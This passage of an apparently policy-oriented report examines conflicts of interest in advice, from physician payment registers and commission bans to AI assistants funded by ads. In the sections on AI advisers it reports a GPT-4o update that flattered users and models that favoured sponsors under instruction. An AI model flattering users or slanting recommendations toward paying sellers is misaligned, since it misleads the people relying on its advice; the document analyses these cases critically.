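Some states had disclosure laws before the federal register opened in September 2014, so researchers can compare them with states where publication was new. If $\bar{Y}$ is the average payment per physician, the estimated effect of publication is

$$(\bar{Y}_{\text{new, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{new, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{old, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old, before}})$$

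If average payments fell from 100 to 95 dollars in the states new to disclosure and from 100 to 97 in the others, the estimated effect of publication would be a fall of 2 dollars. The method works only if payments in both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) estimated in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* that publication reduced monthly payments by 2 per cent on average. The reduction was smaller for widely prescribed drugs and for physicians who had received the most money, the cases that matter most. Federal records begin only in August 2013, when companies and physicians already knew that publication was coming, so a study based on those records would miss payments that had stopped in anticipation.

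The CMS totals do not suggest a large later effect either. General payments rose 26 per cent, from $3.12 billion in 2018 to $3.92 billion in 2025. The reporting threshold, which follows consumer prices, rose 28 per cent over the same period, so general payments stayed roughly level after inflation, even though the register had come to cover more kinds of clinician.

Evidence on whether disclosure changes prescribing is mixed. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found in *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* that early laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on the use of generic drugs and did not reduce spending. In *"Let the Sunshine In"* (2020), Guo and colleagues compared Massachusetts physicians with those just across the state border before and after a 2009 law. Prescriptions in Massachusetts fell in all three drug classes studied. But the Massachusetts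 law also restricted gifts and meals, so disclosure may not account for the whole decline.

### Whether patients use the register

In *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (2017), Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed 3,542 American adults around the time the database opened and matched respondents' physicians to the payment records. In the previous year, 65 per cent of respondents had seen a physician who had received a payment, but only 5 per cent knew whether their own physician had. Twelve per cent knew that this information was public.

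Some of the same researchers surveyed people again in 2016, to give the new database time to become known. The share of people who knew that the information was public had risen by about 10 percentage points relative to states that already had disclosure laws. The share who knew whether their own physician had received payments had not measurably changed.

Researchers have also given this information to patients directly. In a randomized trial reported by Rose and colleagues in *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (2021), patients received letters about their physician's industry ties before an appointment. The letters increased what patients knew but had no clear effect on their trust or on whether they kept the appointment. In an earlier study, *A Trial of Disclosing Physicians' Financial Incentives to Patients* (2006), Pearson and colleagues found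 that patients in Boston and Los Angeles who were sent a letter explaining how their medical group paid its physicians understood the incentives better, but their average trust did not change.

The trials make it hard to argue that the register would protect patients if more of them saw it. Patients may have had good reasons to keep their appointments, since a consulting fee may have nothing to do with their illness and they may have waited months to see a specialist.

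### A physician's duty to tell the patient

A public register lets anyone look up payments to a physician, but it does not require the physician to mention them to patients. *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) concerned a physician's duty to tell his own patient about a financial interest. In 1976 John Moore went to the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, with a rare leukaemia. His physician, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, and Moore agreed. According to Moore's complaint, Golde already planned to use part of the spleen for research that might be worth a great deal of money, and did not tell him. Golde later had Moore travel from Seattle several times to give further samples. The university patented a cell line grown from Moore's tissue, and Golde obtained shares in a company that wanted to develop it.

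In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that a physician must disclose research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health but may affect the physician's medical judgement. A patient who is not told of them can sue for lack of informed consent or for breach of fiduciary duty. The court did not decide whether Moore's allegations were true, and it rejected his claim that he still owned the cells taken from his body.

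Even if Open Payments had existed, it would not have warned Moore before the operation, because no company had yet paid Golde for the cells. Under *Moore*, a physician must disclose an interest that may become valuable later, and must do so before the patient consents. The register records payments months after they are made.

The individual duty also has weaknesses. It relies on the person with the conflict to reveal it, and a patient who never learns of the conflict will not sue. Even a patient who finds out may lose. Justice Stanley Mosk pointed out in dissent that Moore would have to prove that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if properly informed, which is difficult when the treatment was medically justified. The duty also bound only the physician, since the court held that the university researcher who worked with Golde and the companies that financed the work had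 no duty to obtain Moore's consent. A register avoids at least the pressure that clients felt in laboratory experiments when an adviser disclosed a conflict in person.

### People who do use the register

A register can protect patients who never consult it if other people use it to find misconduct, or if physicians fear that someone will. All the studies that follow individual physicians' prescribing depend on payment records. Before companies had to name recipients, researchers usually had to rely on surveys or the few states with public data.

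Journalists can compare the register with what physicians disclose elsewhere. In 2018 ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had received millions of dollars from companies and had failed to disclose such ties in dozens of research articles. He resigned within days. The reporters could tell that his disclosures were incomplete without having to judge his research.

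Employers can make the same comparison. The University of Connecticut's notice *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* asks staff to make sure that their public entries match the financial disclosures they gave the university.

US law forbids companies from paying physicians to refer patients in federal health programmes or to prescribe them particular drugs. In a 2020 fraud alert, the inspector general of the federal health department cited Open Payments data showing that companies had paid clinicians nearly $2 billion for speaking over three years. Also in 2020, the device maker Medtronic paid $9.2 million to settle allegations that it had sponsored events at a neurosurgeon's restaurant to induce him to use its products. About $1.1 million of the settlement resolved a claim that Medtronic had failed to report the payments.

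However, companies also use the register. MedScout's chief executive says its customers use the data to inform their commercial strategy. A sales manager could look up which physicians accept a rival's money and make them a better offer. This may offset part of the register's deterrent effect, although nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### A register for AI advisers

A comparable register for AI advisers is hypothetical, and the only guide to its contents is how Open Payments works and where it fails. It would need at least four kinds of entry.

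| Entry | What it would show | Would a dollar threshold catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Who paid the developer, the deploying firm or the operator of a tool the system consults, and for which product | Usually, if it applies to the year's total |
| Ranking payments | Who paid for a higher position, and whether the payment depended on a sale | Often only as a total, because each payment may be tiny |
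| Instructions from the deploying firm | The wording and dates of any standing instruction that favours a product or seller | Not if the firm favours its own product |
| Training objectives | What the developer rewarded, such as completed sales, and who supplied the examples | No |

If a fund company paid five cents each time an assistant recommended its fund, no single payment would reach a threshold of $13.82, but two million recommendations would cost the company $100,000. A threshold based on the yearly total would cover this, but no threshold would cover a bank that told its assistant to favour the bank's own funds, because the bank would pay no one. In the flight-booking tests, the instruction to favour sponsors affected most models more consistently than the size of the commission did. The firm should therefore have to report any instruction that favours a product, regardless of its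 monetary value.

Such a register would also have to be updated faster than Open Payments, because a firm can change an assistant's instructions in minutes, while a physician's consulting contract may last a year. If the firm had to file a dated copy of each version before using it, an examiner could match a client's conversation to the instructions in force at the time.

A firm's instruction to its own system would be harder to verify than a payment to a physician. Both the company and the physician have records of a payment, so each can dispute the other's account. No second party can dispute a firm's entry about its own instructions, so an auditor would need access to the running system to check that they matched the filed version.

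Training objectives would be the least informative entries. An auditor could easily recognise a reward for selling one company's funds, but a developer might truthfully report rewarding customer satisfaction when the system had learned to please clients by confirming what they wanted to do. If the adviser were superhuman, the developer and the auditor might both be unable to tell from the objective what the system had learned.

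Researchers could study the effect of payments to physicians because they could link the payments to Medicare prescriptions. A register for AI advisers would likewise be much more useful alongside records of what each system recommended. It could include monthly counts of how often each system recommended each product, without revealing any client's conversation. If recommendations of a fund doubled after a new instruction took effect, the counts would show it.

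Developers would object that publishing their systems' instructions and objectives would reveal trade secrets and help people manipulate the systems. This is a reasonable concern about the full text of an instruction, but much less so about the fact that it favours a named seller. Open Payments requires companies to report sensitive research payments but delays publishing them. A regulator could likewise receive the full text immediately and publish only the names of the favoured products.

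## Banning conflicted pay

Under disclosure rules, the adviser can still earn a commission, and the client has to correct for its effect on the advice. A ban removes the adviser's reason to slant his advice, so the client does not have to notice, estimate or resist a bias. An auditor can enforce the ban by tracing payments, without judging any recommendation.

In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser weighs the difference between the commissions on two products against $w$, the value to him of being right. If both commissions are zero, he recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the client, however small $w$ is. A ban can therefore work even where nobody would notice a bad recommendation. But if $w$ is close to zero, he has little reason to find out which product is better.

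### Three national bans

Until the UK's Retail Distribution Review took effect on 31 December 2012, fund managers and insurers typically paid the advisers who sold their products, often with a further payment for every year the client stayed. Advisers who recommend retail investments must now agree their charge with the client. The client can have the charge deducted from the investment, but the product's provider no longer sets the amount. The reform also raised the qualifications advisers need, which makes the effect of banning provider payments harder to isolate.

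The ban did not cover mortgages, life insurance that pays out only on death or illness, or sales without advice. Advisers could keep receiving yearly commissions on investments sold before the deadline. Online platforms, through which people buy funds, could take payments from fund managers until April 2014 on new business and April 2016 on existing business. Fees that depended on a sale also remained lawful, so most British Steel advisers could still earn money only if the member transferred. The FCA banned most of these fees for pension transfers in 2020.

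The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages, life insurance and other complex products from 1 January 2013, after a scandal over investment-linked insurance policies whose costs had consumed much of their holders' savings. The ban applied even when the customer bought without advice. A year later it was extended to investment services. Car, home and other general insurance stayed exempt. A Dutch bank that advises on its own mortgages must charge separately for the advice, so it cannot call the advice free and recover the cost through the interest rate.

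Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms became compulsory on 1 July 2013. They banned any benefit, whoever provided it, that could reasonably be expected to influence an adviser's choice of product or the advice given to a retail client. The main exemptions were fees paid by the client, most life insurance sold to individuals, general insurance, basic bank products and commissions under arrangements already in place. A new government loosened the rules by regulation in 2014, but the Senate overturned the change within months. Since 2018 the law has capped commissions on life insurance. In 2019 a royal commission on misconduct in the financial industry recommended ending the remaining older commissions, and Parliament ended them from January 2021.

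### The European Union's rejected compromise

The EU has no general ban on commissions. Since 2018, MiFID II has barred portfolio managers, and advisers who call themselves independent, from keeping them. Other advisers may take commissions if they disclose them and the payments improve the service. The European Commission considered a full ban in early 2023, but Germany and other member states objected. Its Retail Investment Strategy, proposed that May, would have banned commissions only on sales without advice, where the seller has the least influence over the client.

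The Council, which represents the member states, dropped even that ban from its position in June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. It replaced the ban with an "inducement test", which Agence Europe's *Council of European Union adopts its negotiating position on retail investment package* describes as a uniform criterion for the adviser's obligation to act in the client's best interests. The Council's position would also have required advisers to disclose more about what such payments cost and how they affect returns. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed on a text in December 2025, and countries could still introduce their own bans, according to ALCHEMPro's *EU Council, Parliament agree on updated retail investment framework*.

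Parliament's economic committee approved the directive by 33 votes to 23 in June 2026. On 12 November the full Parliament unexpectedly rejected it by 300 votes to 286, with 23 abstentions (Arthur Cox, *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, 2026).

The vote is weak evidence of how much support a ban would have. According to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, most of the opposition came from the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats. René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in Parliament, complained that the text would overload consumers with information and lacked a commission ban. Markus Ferber, a Bavarian conservative, objected to more layers of regulation. The fund industry's European association had also urged members to reject the text, partly because of the inducement test. A stricter text might win over Repasi's side but lose further votes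 on Ferber's side.

William Fry's *Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament can now propose amendments before a second vote. If the amended text departs from the December deal, the Council will have to consider it again, as El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo rechaza la directiva de la estrategia de inversión minorista* (2026) explains. Meanwhile, the 2018 rules still apply, so a bank adviser in Germany can earn a commission on a fund but one in the Netherlands cannot.

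### Prices and sales after the bans

Before the British ban, an actively managed fund typically charged 1.5 per cent a year and passed about half of that to the adviser and the platform. Fund managers then introduced versions without commission at about 0.75 per cent, which cut the fund's yearly charge on £100,000 from £1,500 to £750. But the client now had to pay the platform perhaps £250 and the adviser £500 to £1,000, so the whole service, at £1,500 to £2,000 a year, was often no cheaper than before.

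Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the FCA in 2014, also found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, while some clients paid more for advice. The review found that sales had shifted from products that had paid high commissions to those that had paid little or nothing. That shift is the best evidence that the ban changed recommendations, because it matches the differences in what products had paid advisers. Growth in index funds alone would be weaker evidence, since they also grew quickly in the United States, where commissions remained legal.

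*What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, 2013) found that American funds that paid brokers more attracted more money. It also found that funds went on to perform worse where brokers received a larger share of the sales charge.

A 2018 evaluation for the Dutch finance ministry was broadly favourable to the ban, although other rules on mortgages and insurance changed in the same years. All three countries introduced their bans alongside other changes, and none did so at random, so nobody can say precisely how much a ban changes a client's returns.

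### Who lost access to advice

The main objection to a ban is that people with modest savings lose their advisers. A charge of 1 per cent on savings of £20,000 brings in £200 a year, which pays for an hour or two of an adviser's time. An adviser who has to meet the client, draw up her profile and write a report loses money on her.

Events in the UK partly confirmed this. Several large banks cut back or closed their advice services around the time of the ban, and Lloyds stopped advising customers with less than £100,000 to invest. The government and the FCA then set up a review to find ways of making advice affordable and accessible, as the FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review (FAMR)* explains. The review's 2016 report found that the proportion of firms that wanted clients to have more than £100,000 had risen from 13 per cent in 2013 to 32 per cent in 2015.

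The FCA's later figures look better, but they don't establish what effect the ban had. Adviser numbers rose from 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*, and the number of adults who had received advice rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million, or 8 per cent of UK adults. However, about 40,000 people were advising at the end of 2011, so the FCA's count starts just after many had left. The client figures begin five years after the ban, and a 2015 reform that gave people more choice over their pensions had meanwhile increased demand for advice.

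Investment Executive reports that satisfaction with advice rose from 48 to 56 per cent over the same period. The rise is welcome, but it is weak evidence that the advice was good, since most British Steel members also thought well of their advisers.

Australia, which opponents of bans often cite, made its ban compulsory in 2013, years before its adviser numbers fell steeply. They dropped from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to fewer than 16,000 in 2024, and the typical fee rose by about 40 per cent between 2018 and 2021. During the steep fall, advisers faced a new exam and stricter education rules, and the big banks were leaving the business after the royal commission. The end of the older commissions in 2021 probably drove out some advisers who had relied on them for income, but it was only one cause among several.

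Clients with small savings also paid for advice under the old system, but it looked free because the commission came out of their investments. Once the ban made the price visible, some may have sensibly decided that the advice was not worth it. Others may have given up advice that would have saved them far more than it cost. The objection is therefore sound as a claim that many people go without advice, but much weaker as a reason to bring back commissions, which would attract advisers most strongly to the clients who are easiest to sell to.

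What advisers offer is also part of the problem. King's *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'* reports that the regulator found firms offering similar services at similar prices, which affected how many people sought advice. It also found that 90 per cent of clients were given ongoing advice. Someone who has one question about a pension may not want to pay an adviser every year.

### Targeted support

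Targeted support, which UK firms have been able to offer since April 2026, is cheaper to provide than personal advice because a firm makes one suggestion to a whole group of similar customers. For example, a bank might suggest a ready-made fund to all customers who have kept more than £20,000 in cash for two years, have no expensive debts and do not expect to need the money soon. The firm does not need a full profile of each client, but it needs good grounds to expect the suggestion to leave people in the group better off.

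A reviewer can check one group's definition and one suggestion instead of thousands of personal files. But a firm may recover the cost from the products it suggests, so customers can again receive help that looks free but comes from a company with something to sell. The suggestion may also be a poor match for a customer who fits the definition, for instance if she is about to lose her job. The service is too new for anyone to know whether it reaches people who used to go without advice.

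### What a ban leaves

Many advisers who lost their commissions now charge a percentage of the client's assets. Suppose a client has a mortgage of 300,000 dollars at 5.5 per cent and 800,000 dollars invested with an adviser who charges 1 per cent a year. If she withdraws 300,000 dollars to repay the mortgage, she saves 16,500 dollars of interest in the first year. If she leaves the money in a portfolio that she expects to earn 6 per cent, she can expect 18,000 dollars, less a fee of 3,000 dollars. Repaying the mortgage leaves her 1,500 dollars better off on average, before tax, and spares her the risk of a loss.

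Her adviser's income would fall from 8,000 to 5,000 dollars a year. He could truthfully tell her that the portfolio should earn 6 per cent, more than the 5.5 per cent she pays on the mortgage, but after his fee she should earn less than the mortgage rate. A commission ban does not remove this conflict, because no fund company has paid him anything. The same fee gives him a reason to discourage her from buying an annuity or giving money to her children, and to encourage her to move a workplace pension into the account he manages.

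Australia bans percentage fees on money that a client has borrowed to invest, because an adviser paid that way would gain by getting her into debt. Other ways of charging create different incentives:

| How the client pays | Advice that earns the adviser more | Advice that earns him less |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of assets | Move more savings into the account | Repay a mortgage or buy an annuity |
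| Fee only if a deal goes ahead | Transfer the pension | Leave it where it is |
| Hourly fee | A complicated plan | A short answer |
| Fixed yearly fee | Stay on as a client | Manage without an adviser |

A percentage fee is better than commissions when a client is choosing between funds, because the adviser earns the same whichever one she buys. But he still earns more if she invests her money than if she does something else with it.

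An adviser may also work for the company that makes the product, which can bias the advice even when no outsider pays a commission. In 2018 Australia's securities regulator reported on the advice businesses of the country's five largest financial institutions. Only 21 per cent of the products on their approved lists were their own, but 68 per cent of clients' money went into those products. In three quarters of the files the regulator examined, the adviser had not shown that he had complied with the best-interests duty. Some clients may have preferred one provider for everything, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Fecht, Hackethal and Karabulut (2018), in *Is Proprietary Trading Detrimental to Retail Investors?*, found that German banks sold shares from their own holdings to retail customers and those shares then did poorly.

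Employers can also recreate the incentive of a commission by setting sales targets. In December 2013 the FCA fined Lloyds £28 million over bonus schemes at its banks. Staff who missed their targets could be demoted or have their pay cut, and one adviser sold policies to himself, his wife and a colleague to avoid demotion. If the rule covers pay within the firm as well as payments from outside it, an auditor can find a bonus scheme as easily as a commission.

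### Advertising beside the answer

AI developers have made different choices about taking money from sellers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adult users in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear only on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored and keeps it visually separate from the answer. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads, but does not let advertisers read the chats. It does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or in conversations about sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

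OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." A separate language model, which the company calls the orchestrator, reads the conversation and picks the ad, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The orchestrator evaluates whether an ad would be useful to the user before it evaluates what the ad is worth to the advertiser.

OpenAI's approach is a weaker protection than a ban. Under a ban, an auditor can check whether payments from sellers have stopped. OpenAI takes the money and keeps it away from the system that writes the answers, so an auditor also has to check that separation. The auditor could ask ChatGPT the same thousand shopping questions before and after a group of companies start to advertise, and compare how often it names them with how often it names similar companies that never advertised. If mentions of the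 advertisers rose relative to the others, the auditor would have grounds to investigate but not proof, because companies that start advertising may also improve their websites at the same time. OpenAI's account of its design is plausible, but it is not a substitute for such a test.

Even complete separation of ads from ChatGPT's answers protects only the answers. Suppose a user asks how to deal with $5,000 of card debt, and ChatGPT truthfully suggests that she ask her bank for a lower rate. A lender's ad below that answer would reach her just as she was deciding what to do. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes this as the attraction for advertisers, whose customers explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT. Most campaigns now use per-click pricing or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. OpenAI's income therefore depends partly on what users do next, as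 a commission does, even though the system that advises them has no part in the payment.

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly, and on 31 August the company announced a yearly rate of 1 billion dollars in advertising revenue. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads reached 89 countries. The company also wants businesses to deal with users in "more native ways", and Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that it began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September. A user who talks to one of these agents gets a sales conversation instead of a labelled ad box. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a chatbot told to persuade swayed far more people than placement alone did, even with a label.

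OpenAI defends advertising much as the financial industry defends commissions. It argues that many people will never pay for a subscription and that ads fund better free access for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) makes wider access the first of its five principles. A free assistant with ads may be better than none, but funding it this way makes people with the least money the most likely to get advice with ads attached. They can turn ads off on the free tier if they accept fewer messages a day.

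Anthropic has chosen something closer to a ban. *Claude is a space to think* promises no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, and no advertiser influence or product placement in its answers. It gives the example of a user who mentions that she sleeps badly. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, while one that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell her. Anthropic also argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a developer a reason to keep people talking. OpenAI denies having acted on any such incentive and promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

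Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude is voluntary, and the company says it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the policy. British advisers break their regulator's rules if they take commissions, so their clients have more assurance than Claude's users. Competition gives Anthropic some reason to keep the promise. The company mocked chatbot advertising in commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl, and Claude's daily downloads more than tripled within weeks, peaking at about 225,000, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. A successful Super Bowl commercial might have raised downloads whatever its message, so the figures do not show how much users value an assistant without ads.

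### Incentives without advertisers

Anthropic depends on subscriptions and business contracts, so it goes too far in claiming that Claude's only incentive, when someone asks it to compare mortgage rates, is to give a helpful answer. A fixed subscription does have one clear advantage over the 1 per cent fee. If a client pays 20 dollars a month for an assistant, its developer earns the same whether she repays her mortgage or stays invested. But the developer loses that income if she cancels, so it gains from advice that keeps her subscribed. The assistant might give her a good answer about the mortgage and still never suggest that she has learned enough to make such decisions alone, or that she should see a human adviser. Where customers pay by usage, longer answers also bring in more money.

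User approval can distort advice without any payment. Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. An adviser trained this way would have been dangerous for the steelworkers who already wanted to leave their pension scheme, because agreeing with them would have earned the best rating.

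Developers also sell their own products, including more expensive subscriptions and services that make purchases for the user. Anthropic hopes that Claude will handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, provided the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. That condition would stop unwanted promotion, but a developer that took a share of each sale would still have a conflict of interest, because an assistant asked to book a hotel has to choose which one.

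A rule for AI advisers could forbid most conflicted incentives the way Australia's rule forbids conflicted benefits, by judging an incentive by its likely effect rather than by who pays it. It could prohibit shares of sales, standing instructions that favour the developer's own products, and training that rewards completed purchases, renewals or time spent. An auditor with access to the training records could check for each of these without knowing whether any piece of advice was good. But a regulator cannot simply ban user approval as a training signal, because asking users whether an answer helped them is also one of the main ways a developer learns what helps.

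## When a client's consent to a conflict counts

Bans do not remove every conflict of interest, and clients can consent to many of those that remain. But courts and regulators do not accept every signature as consent. They look at what the adviser told the client and, in some fields, at whether the deal was fair.

### Full and fair disclosure

A US investment adviser may keep a conflict of interest if he makes full and fair disclosure of it and the client gives informed consent. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, the disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. Telling her only that he has "conflicts" is not enough, and he cannot write that he "may" have a conflict when he already has one. In 2016 the SEC ruled against the Robare Group, an advisory firm that had disclosed that it might receive a certain kind of payment when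 it already had an arrangement to receive it.

An adviser can disclose that it "may" have a conflict when the conflict does not exist yet but could reasonably arise. A developer that does not know whether its AI adviser favours certain products falls between that case and one where the conflict already exists. If a simple test would reveal the bias, the client learns from "may" only that the developer has not tested for it.

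An adviser's disclosure has to put the client in a position to understand the conflict, but the adviser does not have to find out whether she understood it. She can consent without signing anything, by keeping him as her adviser after the disclosure. So a client who never opens her adviser's brochure can apparently consent to the conflicts it describes.

An adviser may not infer or accept a client's consent if he knows, or reasonably should know, that the client does not understand the nature and import of the conflict. The SEC bases this limit on its 1948 decision against Arleen Hughes, who sold her advisory clients securities that she owned. She had them sign an agreement that left out essential facts and that some of them did not understand.

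This limit could restrict a superhuman adviser more than a human one. A human adviser can honestly misjudge what a client has understood, but a system that forecasts what clients will believe should detect when one has misread a disclosure. The firm behind it could then hardly claim it had no reason to know.

Some conflicts are too complex for an adviser to explain their nature, size and likely effect to an ordinary client. The SEC requires the adviser to eliminate such a conflict, or to reduce it until he can explain it. The insurer Allianz told the SEC that it had never come across a conflict it could not fully disclose. AI advisers may have many such conflicts, because the size of a payment can have little effect on their bias, as in the flight-booking tests. On the SEC's reasoning, a firm that cannot tell clients how far a conflict changes its assistant's advice should remove or reduce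 the conflict. This puts the burden on the firm instead of the client, although the firm is the first to judge whether it can explain the conflict.

### Consent in agency law

The SEC also cites section 8.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. Under that section, a client's consent excuses a breach of loyalty only if the agent

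1. acts in good faith when he asks for it,
2. discloses every material fact that he knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she has indicated that she already knows it or does not want to,
3. otherwise deals fairly with her, and
4. asks about a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

The second condition could require surprisingly extensive disclosure when the adviser is an AI. Suppose a firm has tested two accurate descriptions of the same conflict, and 80 per cent of clients accept it after reading one and 50 per cent after reading the other. A client about to read the first description might well want to know that. Human advisers seldom have such figures, but a firm that tests its wording does. The condition also has a gap, because a persuasive adviser could lead a client to indicate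 that she would rather not hear the details.

### When the deal must also be fair

Trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit, face a stricter rule. Langbein (2005) explains in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that a trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. Under the "no further inquiry" rule, if a trustee buys trust property for himself, the beneficiary can have the sale undone, and the court will not ask whether the sale was a good one. An Ohio court wrote in 1875 that the rule applies "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

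The beneficiary's consent can make a sale to the trustee binding, but only if she knew her rights and the material facts, and only if the terms were objectively fair and reasonable. Suppose a trust owns a house worth 400,000 dollars and the trustee wants to buy it for himself. If he pays 450,000 dollars without her consent or a court's approval, she can still undo the sale. If he tells her everything and she agrees to 400,000, the sale stands. If she agrees to 340,000, her consent does not protect him, even though she had the same information.

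Similarly, the American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer who does business with a client to get her informed consent in writing. The terms must also be fair and reasonable, and he must give her a reasonable chance to consult an independent lawyer.

Langbein writes that consent in both trust law and company law depends on substantive fairness and on thorough disclosure to people competent to evaluate the transaction. If the adviser were superhuman, there might be no one competent to evaluate it. The fairness requirement helps a client whose adviser has talked her into a bad deal. If the deal is for a house, a court can ask a surveyor what the house is worth, and persuading the client does not change that value. Advice to leave a pension scheme is harder for a court to judge.

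### Langbein's case against the strict rule

Langbein nevertheless thinks that the "no further inquiry" rule is too strict. He argues that conflicts of interest are everywhere and many do no harm. His dentist profits from recommending a gold crown, yet patients still use dentists. The rule dates from about two centuries ago, when the courts that supervised trusts were so bad at establishing facts that avoiding the task made sense. Courts now have effective procedures for finding facts, and trustees keep better records. Company law once had the same rule and abandoned it. Legislatures and courts have also made many exceptions for banks that act as trustees, such as one that lets them deposit trust money with themselves.

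A trustee can already ask a court to approve a conflicted deal in advance, and the court decides whether it is in the beneficiary's best interest. But Langbein points out that this is public, slow and expensive. He would let a trustee defend a deal afterwards by proving that the trustee acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.

Melanie Leslie answered Langbein in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005), arguing that beneficiaries are badly placed to monitor trustees and so need a rule that deters self-dealing without requiring them to prove that a deal was bad. *Pernicious Loyalty* describes a similar reason for strict loyalty rules in general: a fiduciary's broad discretion is hard to monitor and so invites abuse. Langbein acknowledges that most beneficiaries cannot remove a trustee without cause or sell their interest in a trust as a shareholder can sell shares.

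Langbein's proposal is attractive for an ordinary trustee with good records, because the trustee would carry the burden of proof and some useful deals would survive. But it depends on a court being able to tell afterwards whether a deal was good. With a superhuman adviser, a court might have every record and still be unable to tell. The original reason for the strict rule would then apply again, since a court can establish that an adviser had a stake in a deal without evaluating the deal. The strict rule would give more certainty, but clients would lose some beneficial conflicted deals.

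### How true statements can mislead

A client can know about her adviser's conflict, hear nothing false and reason perfectly, and still gain nothing from his advice. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow explained how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully to a judge. An adviser can likewise choose a screening test and report its result truthfully to his client.

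Suppose a product suits 30 of every 100 clients. A client buys it if she thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that it suits her, so nobody buys without advice. The adviser earns a commission on every sale. He designs a test that passes everyone the product suits and three in seven of the rest. He truthfully tells each client about his commission, how often the test makes mistakes, and whether she passed. He then recommends the product to everyone who passed.

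All 30 of the clients whom the product suits pass, and so do 30 of the other 70. A client who passes can work out the probability that the product suits her:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

That is just enough for her to buy, so the adviser sells to 60 clients out of 100. The product does not suit 30 of those 60, although each reasoned correctly from what he told her.

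If each client the product suits gains 1,000 dollars by buying it and every other buyer loses 1,000 dollars, the buyers' gains and losses cancel out, and the clients as a group are no better off than if they had never met the adviser. A test that passed only the 30 clients the product suits would have gained them 30,000 dollars in total.

More generally, if a product suits a share $p$ of clients and they buy when the probability reaches $t$, where $t$ is greater than $p$, the adviser can sell to a share

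$$\frac{p}{t}$$

Clients who insist on 90 per cent certainty that a product suits them get much better advice. Only about 33 in 100 buy, and about three of those get the wrong product. But an adviser who first persuaded clients to accept 40 per cent certainty could sell to 75 in 100, and 45 of those would get the wrong product. The model leaves out this kind of influence because it takes the client's aims as fixed.

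The result rests on strong assumptions. The adviser must choose his test before he sees any results, and he cannot change the test or misreport the results. The client knows how the test works, correctly believes at the start that the product suits 30 per cent of people, and has no other source of information. Human advisers rarely commit themselves so firmly. In Crawford and Sobel's model, where the adviser can say whatever he likes after learning the truth, the client believes him less. A firm with an AI adviser could come closer to Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions, because it can set in advance how the system makes recommendations and publish the error rates.

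Real clients are likely to do worse than the ones in the model, because few of them know how often an adviser recommends a product to people it does not suit. If clients assumed that passing the test always meant the product suited them, the adviser could use a test that everybody passed and sell to all 100.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The clients in the model change their minds only as far as the evidence justifies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems and skilled humans can change real people's minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

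In the first three experiments, each participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader. Nobody told her whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

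| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
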